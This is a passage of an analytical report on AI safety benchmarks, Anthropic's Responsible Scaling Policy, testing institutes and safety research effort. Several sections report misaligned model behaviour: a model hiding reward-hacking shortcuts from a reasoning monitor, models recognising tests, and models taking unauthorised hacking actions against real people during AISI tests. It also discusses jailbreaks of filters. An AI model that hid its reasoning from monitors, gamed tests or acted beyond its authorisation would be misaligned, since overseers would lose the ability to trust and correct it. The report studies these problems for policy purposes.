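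| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The paper found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table.

A benchmark's topic was a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlated with capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS mostly tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does in a game. Tests of resistance to attack also differed. Scores on older tests that used misleading wording correlated with capability, but scores on newer jailbreak tests did not.

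Two measures of the same property can differ in how closely they track general knowledge. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, so the first does better only because it knows more. In the study, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a general knowledge test, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

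BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure, even though those results had a correlation of 76.8% with capability. BBQ's designers had not intended the clear questions to be used this way. Doctors made a similar mistake with the heart-rhythm drugs when they relied on an accepted measure in patients for whom nobody had checked it.

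Ren and colleagues propose that safety research prioritize metrics that are not highly correlated with scale. They ask designers of new benchmarks to report the correlation, and developers not to claim a safety improvement unless safety has improved by more than general progress would explain. They acknowledge that a low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good; random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

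The figures come from older models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than current ones, and correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suspected that one of the older attack tests had measured something separate from ability in earlier models but no longer did. The sample was also small. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%, and models from the same company are not fully independent, which widens the range. The results at the top and bottom of the table are much more reliable than those near the cut-off.

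### Safety that improves with capability

One objection to the proposed rule is that a property can improve with capability and still be a safety property. Suppose an AI model advises nurses on drug doses, and more capable versions make fewer dangerous errors. A benchmark of dosing errors would have a correlation close to 100% with capability, so the rule would make it a low priority, even though patients would be safer with the better version.

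Ren and colleagues accept that a correlated benchmark can capture a real safety property, but they argue that if general progress will probably fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a research project, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding whether a hospital may use the model next month. The regulator needs to know how often the model makes errors, and a rank correlation does not show this, because the best model in a group can still be wrong 30% of the time.

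The correlation matters to a regulator when a rule relies on several tests together. If most of them track general ability, a more capable model will look safer overall, even though the same gains may have increased its knowledge of biological weapons. The WMDP results suggest that this knowledge would increase unless the developer took steps to suppress it.

If scores on a required safety test rise with general capability, a company may be able to pass by training a larger model, without taking safety researchers off other work. Such a test would displace little safety research, but it would not reward the company for doing more of it either.

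### Known dangers and pass rates

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for dangers that researchers had defined in advance, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of dangers people already anticipate. Five drew on problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but usually ignored in safety tests, and two looked for kinds of failure nobody had foreseen.

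Tests for known dangers are worthwhile, as the Navy's submarine inspections show, but a high score could give a regulator unjustified confidence about dangers that nobody has listed.

In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or failure rate. Engineers usually define risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and Yu and colleagues argue that these rates omit both. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

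One proposed way to account for likelihood is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and hate 0.14%. This gives about 1 unsafe answer about self-harm and 7 involving hate per 100,000 requests of all kinds. The estimated exposure is therefore more than six times as high for hate as for self-harm, although the failure rate is only about twice as high.

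This correction could mislead a regulator of frontier AI because it gives almost no weight to rare requests. One useful answer about a pathogen could do more harm than thousands of insults. The dangers named in the European and American laws are rare and extreme, so their severity matters more than their frequency. Severity is also much harder to estimate.

Yu and colleagues also describe safety scores as proxies for proxies. A designer turns a broad idea such as harmlessness into a set of prompts, then turns the model's answers into a number. Each step can lose part of what the designer meant to measure. For example, 68% of the benchmarks consisted of single exchanges, although people often use AI over long conversations. If a toxicity score falls by half, nobody knows whether users suffer half as much harm. Yu and colleagues caution that their counts depend on human judgement and indicate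 trends rather than precise measurements.

### Training until the tests pass

A company can also weaken a valid test by how it uses the results. A critic of the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models raised this problem in 2025. Developers run the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and use the results to guide further training. If they continue until a model passes, every model they release will have passed, so passing is weaker evidence of safety.

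An invented example shows how much retesting can weaken the evidence from a pass. Of 100 models, 10 have a hidden flaw. The test passes 90% of the sound models and 20% of the flawed ones. If every model takes the test once, 81 sound models and 2 flawed ones pass, so the risk that a passing model is flawed falls from 10% to 2.4%. Developers might instead retrain each model that fails and test it again, up to ten times, with an independent chance of passing each time. If the retraining never removes the flaw, nearly all the sound models and 9 of the 10 flawed ones will eventually pass. The risk is then 9%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass.

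The result depends on what the retraining does. If each round has an even chance of removing the flaw, only about 3 of the 100 models will still have it when they pass. Repeated testing is then useful because developers learn what to repair. An outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell these two cases apart.

Anthropic staff who had worked on the system card replied that they had not trained the model very hard against their alignment tests. They said that when a test had heavily guided training, they gave more weight to other tests in the final judgement, although they had not kept any test completely untouched until the end. They also said that the assessment was never meant to be a safety case. Anthropic now treats the problem as a risk in its own right, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on contamination and "Goodharting".

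A regulator could ask how many versions of a model a company had tested and which tests had guided training. It could also have an outside evaluator hold back some tests and run them once, at the end. However, developers could not use the held-back tests to fix the model, and a company that failed one would learn something about it before the next attempt.

### Training pressure that hid the problem

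Google has given an unusually clear example of a metric failing under pressure. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for misconduct, often with the help of another model. One such form of misconduct is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses a small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept discussing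 shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

Judged by how often it mentioned shortcuts, this model would have seemed to improve greatly while its behaviour was getting worse. This is causal Goodhart, because the pressure reduced the mentions without reducing the shortcuts. The finding comes from one run that was not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size in other models. A law that set a target for fewer admitted shortcuts could push companies towards the same result.

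### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls it a key issue for model evaluations in general. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did something similar in emissions tests, but an AI model can pick up the ability in training without anyone intending it.

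Models' written reasoning shows that they now commonly suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

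The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it cheated. A model can consider this without believing it, and one that does believe it may still behave as it would elsewhere. It would be more informative to compare the figure with how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If the two rates are similar, its behaviour in tests may be quite representative. The greatest danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary use.

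The written record may also be incomplete. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo stands to benefit from evaluators getting more access, but the Google result supports its concern, since training changed what a model wrote without a matching change in what it did. A developer that penalised models for mentioning tests could similarly produce a low count of evaluation awareness even if the models still recognised the tests.

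More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a way to simulate a model's normal working environment so closely that none of the models tested could reliably tell the simulation from real data. That was in April, and newer models may be better at telling them apart. In a later round of tests, AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research but listed increasing evaluation awareness among its reservations.

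Awareness of being tested also makes good results harder to interpret. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI models took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the tests. AISI (2026) attributes the most severe case to Claude Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better in later assessments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Under a rule based only on the score, the company would get credit for better training in either case.

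Developers have started to combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses where each falls short. A company would be less likely to satisfy all of these by accident than to pass one benchmark by accident.

Better evidence also takes more skilled work. A company can run a fixed list of questions automatically, but building a convincing simulation or studying a model's internal activity requires people who could otherwise be doing substantive safety research, although this work is sometimes itself safety research. The benchmark studies support the premise that what an outsider can audit differs from what matters for safety. They do not yet show where researchers spend their time, because none recorded who did the testing or what those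 people would have worked on instead.

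## Testimony and documents from AI companies

Staff at AI companies are better placed than outsiders to describe how a rule has affected their work. The most direct account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic replaced the policy with a looser version on 24 February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day, Karnofsky (2026) explained what he thought the old rules had achieved and how they had distorted the company's safety work.

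### What the old policy required

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a chemical or biological weapon required ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

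The laws in California, New York and the EU derive partly from this policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and describe these frameworks as a foundation for all three laws.

### Defences that the policy produced

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives help it should refuse. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the RSP. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that watch for dangerous content, largely because the policy put pressure on the company to make its models resist jailbreaks.

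Engineers then had to build the filters into the company's products and keep the filters fast and cheap to run. Other staff helped customers when the filters blocked harmless questions, decided which customers to exempt, and made sure that partners offering the models ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous, but a publicly declared goal gave the officer in charge of the policy a reason to insist that they do the work.

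Some of the paperwork was useful too. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place gave the company a much better idea of its biggest weaknesses. Staff who later wanted to relax a filter had to consider how they would explain the change in the next update. In the multitask model, this was compliance work with a negative k.

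Karnofsky is less sure that the defences deserved all the effort they received. He concedes that the researchers who built the classifiers might have spent their time better. The policy clearly led to safety research in this case, but may have displaced other safety research of equal value.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the defences barely mattered because an attacker could get past them in about 10 hours. His example involved sarin, a chemical weapon that the protections did not cover at the time. One of the people who found that weakness said that a later attack on the biological filters took about 40 hours, and that Anthropic had since patched the flaw. Neither 10 nor 40 hours of work would deter a determined group, although an attacker who makes many attempts is easier to detect.

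### Diverted staff and distorted priorities

Karnofsky warns that rules that require a lot of work for a modest gain in safety can divert safety-minded staff from their top priorities, because these staff often do much of the work that a policy like the RSP creates. This supports the premise that the same people do compliance work and safety research. He adds that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may try to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

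He describes these as risks and does not estimate how much time the company lost. The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides a more concrete case. The original policy required a comprehensive round of testing after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. This is very close to what critics of regulation predict, although the company had written the rule itself. Anthropic took about a year to correct the mistake, and a legislature might have taken longer.

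The policy also affected which security work Anthropic did first. The company concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the large files. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

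Staff disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not. If they were right, he believes the company would probably have met the standard even without the new limits. In May 2025, the same month it activated the protections, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of people, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing illustrates how a company that writes its own standard can also make that standard easier to meet.

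The policy put the most pressure on risk assessment. Its next levels implied protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection that quickly without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had those capabilities could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked them, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

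Similar pressure is more likely under the EU's Code of Practice, where a finding of high risk can delay a release, than under the American state laws, which do not require a pause after any finding.

### A test for a good target

Karnofsky concludes that a target should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A target is robustly beneficial if the work is still worth doing given what else the same effort could achieve. The table applies his test to goals under the old policy.

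| Goal | Ambitious? | Achievable? | Robustly beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Uncertain, since weaker protection on more topics might have been better |
| Protect weights, but not from sophisticated insiders | Not very | Yes | Uncertain, since broader security might have been better |
| Protect weights from sophisticated insiders too | Yes | Not in the time available | Uncertain, for the same reason |
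| Protect weights from state-backed attackers | Yes | Not without a pause or something close to it | Not if one company does it alone |

The company based its original goals on what would make risk low, without checking whether it could meet them. When the goals were out of reach, staff had to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would not meet the standard.

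A regulator would find the test hard to apply, because companies know best what is achievable but also gain from describing a difficult target as impossible. Relying on their advice could leave it with targets as weak as the offshore drilling industry's standards. But a law can bind every competitor at once. That would weaken Karnofsky's objection to the last goal in the table, which is largely about one company slowing down while others continue.

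### What version 3 separates

Karnofsky thinks the old policy was trying to do three jobs at once, and version 3 gives each its own document or section:

- Recommendations for the whole industry describe what Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risks low. The company no longer promises to follow all of them by itself.
- Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain its decisions to proceed.
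- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for the company. It grades its own progress, and missing a goal does not stop a release.

One Roadmap goal was a real research problem. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared its findings with those from several months of bounties, and completed the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Other goals were easier to meet. Anthropic counted a goal on ambitious security research as complete once it had chosen and begun two projects, and another once staff had written an internal report on data retention.

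The Risk Reports also require expert work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than sixty pages to whether a model might pursue harmful aims of its own, with evidence from experiments on deliberately flawed training. Lawyers could not write those pages without the researchers. Some of the work is probably substantive safety research, and some is writing it up.

Karnofsky expected honest assessments to become easier once a bad result no longer implied a pause, and a later event fits his prediction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. The company based this on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, such an announcement could have obliged it to stop.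 But companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the looser policy may not explain the announcement.

### The critics' case and GovAI's analysis

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on these assurances and that breaking them will make future cooperation between companies and governments harder. In a second post, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for each release, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument.

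Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and that he never saw a unilateral pause as its main purpose. The old text did include an exception for cases where competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. Habryka himself called the old policy "obviously unworkable", so he and Karnofsky disagree more about accountability than about whether the rules were badly designed.

Another commenter, aysja, challenged Karnofsky's remedy. Even if the threat of a pause tempted staff to understate risk, aysja argued, removing it also removes a barrier to releasing a dangerous model, while commercial pressure remains and will grow as models become more valuable. Karnofsky replied that rigid promises do not necessarily reduce risk, and that people can feel pressure even when a company's governance has not failed.

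Anthropic has since delayed a release, although no binding rule required it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop protections, including against unauthorised hacking. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company made a long and costly pause. Six weeks may be too short to qualify, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, not in development.

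Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. However, they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap. A staffing commitment would address the worry about displacement, because managers could not meet it by moving researchers onto reports.

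### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky led the work on version 3, so evidence that the old rules did harm supports his case for replacing them. One commenter pointed out that, through his marriage, he stands to gain financially from Anthropic's success. His praise for the jailbreak defences is more persuasive because he was crediting the policy he was replacing. However, he had helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and may want them to look effective.

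The RSP also differed from a law in that no inspector enforced it and the company could rewrite it, which should have made the distortions milder. Revision was slow, however, and the company adopted the changes a year after Karnofsky began pushing for them in February 2025. A pause would also have cost Anthropic far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so the pressure on risk assessments may have been worse than under a law.

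The only estimate of scale comes from an outsider, Habryka, who first suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the RSP. Karnofsky objected that the policy had organised a lot of that work but that much of it would have made sense anyway. Habryka then lowered his guess to 15–20% of the work at Anthropic. His guess covers how much work the policy caused, but not what those people would have done without it.

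### A separate framework for the law

Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. Anthropic said the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

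Because the voluntary policy is separate from the legal framework, researchers can set a difficult goal in the Roadmap without risking the fine that California can impose for breaking the framework. They can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026.

The legal framework could become a minimum that lawyers maintain, leaving auditors and regulators to check the less ambitious document. Anthropic argued in December that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. About two months later, it dropped the implied promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It did so openly, but the episode shows that a legal duty to follow one document does little to protect promises in another.

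The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which the new RSP leaves out of its list of catastrophic risks. If the company's experts are right about which risks matter most, the law makes them spend time on lesser ones. But the hacking incidents later in 2026 suggest that cyberattacks belong on the law's list.

The law may have added little work for Anthropic, which described it as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed. A developer that had published less would have had more to do. The testimony includes no record of how a company's safety staff spent their time before and after a law took effect, either in Karnofsky's post or in Anthropic's announcement of its legal framework. Almost all the evidence also comes from a single company that supported the law.

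A company may also do more than the law requires in order to recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when candidates told them this. If he is right, making a practice compulsory removes it as a selling point, and companies competing for safety researchers have a reason to adopt another.

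### Deadlines tied to a release

Some researchers think the timing of a requirement matters as much as its content. AI companies are in a hurry to release models, so if a report can delay a release, managers will make sure staff finish it on time, whatever its quality. Safety researchers drop other work to write a report they could have written better, and with less effort, on a normal schedule.

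A deadline at release may also come too late. Companies use new models internally before release, when a model could already sabotage research or be stolen. Concentrating checks on release encourages people to think a model is harmless until customers have it.

The proposed remedy is to require reports every quarter, or within about a month after a release. One report could then cover several models, including any used internally that are much more capable than the company's public ones. SB 53 requires both public reports tied to releases and roughly quarterly summaries to the state on internal use.

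With regular reporting, a dangerous model may be in use before anyone outside the company has read about it. This is tolerable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so that results for one are informative about the next, and if safeguards are strong enough to cover the difference. If AI doubles the pace of progress, each quarterly report will have to cover twice as much change, and reports would need to be more frequent. Regular reporting would also take some influence away from the regulator, because a company is most willing to cooperate when it needs permission to release something.

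Quarterly deadlines can also rush work, as Anthropic's three-month testing schedule did. A report on existing evidence should take less time than a full round of tests, but only if the regulator accepts older results. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a regular schedule, although the company must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In July 2026 it decided that a report could describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add recent changes at short notice.

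### Outside testers with days instead of weeks

Commercial deadlines shorten safety testing even where no law sets a deadline. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had much less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model that limited how many requests they could send.

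Suppose a thorough evaluation needs 20,000 requests, and four testers evenly share a limit of 5,000 a day. Each can send 1,250 a day, so each would need 16 days to finish an evaluation. A tester who gets only four days can send a quarter of the requests. That roughly doubles the margin of error due to chance and leaves no time to investigate odd results.

Money is another constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said someone had asked the company to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty could cost $1 million to $2 million.

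Some evaluators want to test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important threshold, because a model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. A week before his comments were published, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

These accounts come from a small number of testers, who have an interest in getting more access. Still, they weaken the assumption that careful testing would flourish without regulation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short testing windows and limited access on companies letting testers in voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". A legal right of access would make testers less dependent on companies' goodwill, and the EU's Code recommends giving them twenty business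 days, far longer than some now get.

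## Money, staff and papers in AI evaluation research

Evaluation research has grown quickly since 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test advanced AI models. This growth is not strong evidence that regulation crowds in safety research, because the institute with the largest known budget belongs to Britain, which has no dedicated AI law.

### Public testing institutes

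The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only once they understood it better, so ministers wanted research to come before rules. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its parent department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread evenly over the four years to 2029–30, this would raise AISI's budget to £90 million a year, 50% more than planned.

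According to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. It also provides its evaluation software, Inspect, for free. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how an AISI team got the newest version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours. The team shares such findings with the companies, which then try to fix the problem.

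The American institute is much smaller. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was recently renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds half of a two-year loan and puts the institute's funding at about $15 million. It estimates that the institute would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The president has requested $27 million for 2027.

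Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor proposed an amendment raising this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. CAISSI's budget is only part of what the federal government spends on measuring AI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes a separate instruction from Congress to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science at NIST, CAISSI's parent agency.

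More money would not guarantee more published science. NIST has released CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, but in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the center still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials will move to the White House. Unpublished results may help officials, but researchers outside the government cannot check or build on them.

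Transformer also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, in recent safety documents, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their models but did not credit CAISI with finding any. Neither institute has regulatory powers, so legal authority does not explain the difference. AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, and its government let it publish.

### What European law has paid for

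The EU's AI Office does have legal powers. The European Commission has said that the office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other tasks, such as promoting the use of AI. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work to help the office monitor compliance, including evaluations of the risks named in the Code of Practice. The AI Act clearly caused this spending, because the Commission needs such tests to enforce Article 55. The total is roughly an eighth of what Britain had planned to spend on AISI in a single year.

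| Body | Funding | Staff | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| US CAISSI | About $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan | Less than a third of AISI's | None |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million for outside technical work, in addition to its own running costs | More than 125, on all its tasks | Can demand information and access, and impose fines |

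The larger effect of European law may be on what companies spend. The Code requires outside evaluators in many cases, but companies rarely publish what they pay them, so nobody can say how much new business the requirement has created. It might be less than expected if companies can meet the requirement with free testing. METR, for example, relies on donations and has not charged AI companies for its evaluations. In such cases, the law gives an evaluator more work but no money to hire people.

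Mandatory audits should produce clearer evidence because someone has to pay the auditors. The Illinois audits begin in 2028. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISSI, though Transformer reports that the draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress. For now, New York City's rule on hiring software is the best example of a law that creates paying customers for AI auditors.

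Public grants for substantive safety research have also come mainly from Britain. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme that awards up to £200,000 per project. In 2025 AISI also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. The project was initially worth £15 million, and companies and charities contributed to it. No AI law required either programme.

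Regulation had some influence on the British spending. Ministers founded the institute partly to prepare for future rules, and companies may have given it access partly because they hoped to avoid stricter ones. But a country can evidently fund evaluation science without first imposing duties on developers, so the field's growth can't automatically be counted as a benefit of regulation.

### Counting safety staff

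Companies mostly do not disclose how many people work on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone in such roles at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Any such figure depends on how safety staff are defined. An engineer who speeds up a filter for questions about pathogens could count as safety, product or compliance staff.

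If the true number is around 300, AISI's technical staff alone equal about a third of it, so public hiring is large enough to affect the supply of researchers. Some of the people it attracts would otherwise have worked for AI companies. According to The Star, Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that broke ChatGPT's safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. CAISI's head of safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI.

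A count of evaluators overstates what the field has gained if some of them would have done safety research anyway. If AISI hires ten people, of whom six would otherwise have done safety research at a company and four would have worked on making chatbots more capable, safety work gains only four people. Substantive safety research may even shrink. The six might still do more good at the institute, because they can publish results that a company would have kept private.

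### Counting safety papers

Published papers are easier to count. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written at five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched for words such as "safety" and "bias", then used an AI model to discard papers that were not about safety or reliability. The model assigned each of the remaining 1,178 papers to one of eight topics. The researchers split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

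After this adjustment, about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety or reliability. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Output on both topics accelerated, while the companies' attention to bias declined. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', covered high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

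Evaluation makes up a growing share of the companies' published safety research, but alignment research has grown too. A rising share for evaluation need not mean that it is displacing alignment research. If, hypothetically, companies published 20 alignment papers and 10 evaluation papers in one year, and 40 of each three years later, evaluation would have gone from a third of the total to half while alignment research doubled. Alignment research might still have grown faster if fewer people had worked on evaluation, and counting papers cannot rule that out.

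The count ends in March 2025, five months before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply and nine months before California's law took effect. The growth up to that point therefore cannot have been a response to duties already in force, though companies may have prepared for these laws in advance, and voluntary policies such as Anthropic's already required evaluations. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks. They would prefer more research on how AI products affect people in use, so they might welcome a rule that moved researchers away from some topics that other safety researchers want to protect.

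The count also understates evaluation work because it leaves out AISI, METR and Apollo Research, as well as system cards, where companies publish many of the tests that laws now require. Its definition of alignment, however, includes making a model functional and helpful, so some of the apparent growth in alignment research may be ordinary product improvement.

Citations are an even less reliable guide. The companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities', but the data omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, a large number next to OpenAI's recorded total of 17,709. Paper counts can also mislead. The number of public AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be keeping more of its research private. If its safety researchers published fewer papers after a law took effect, a drop caused by secrecy could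 be mistaken for evidence that regulation had displaced research.

### Whether evaluation absorbs too much effort

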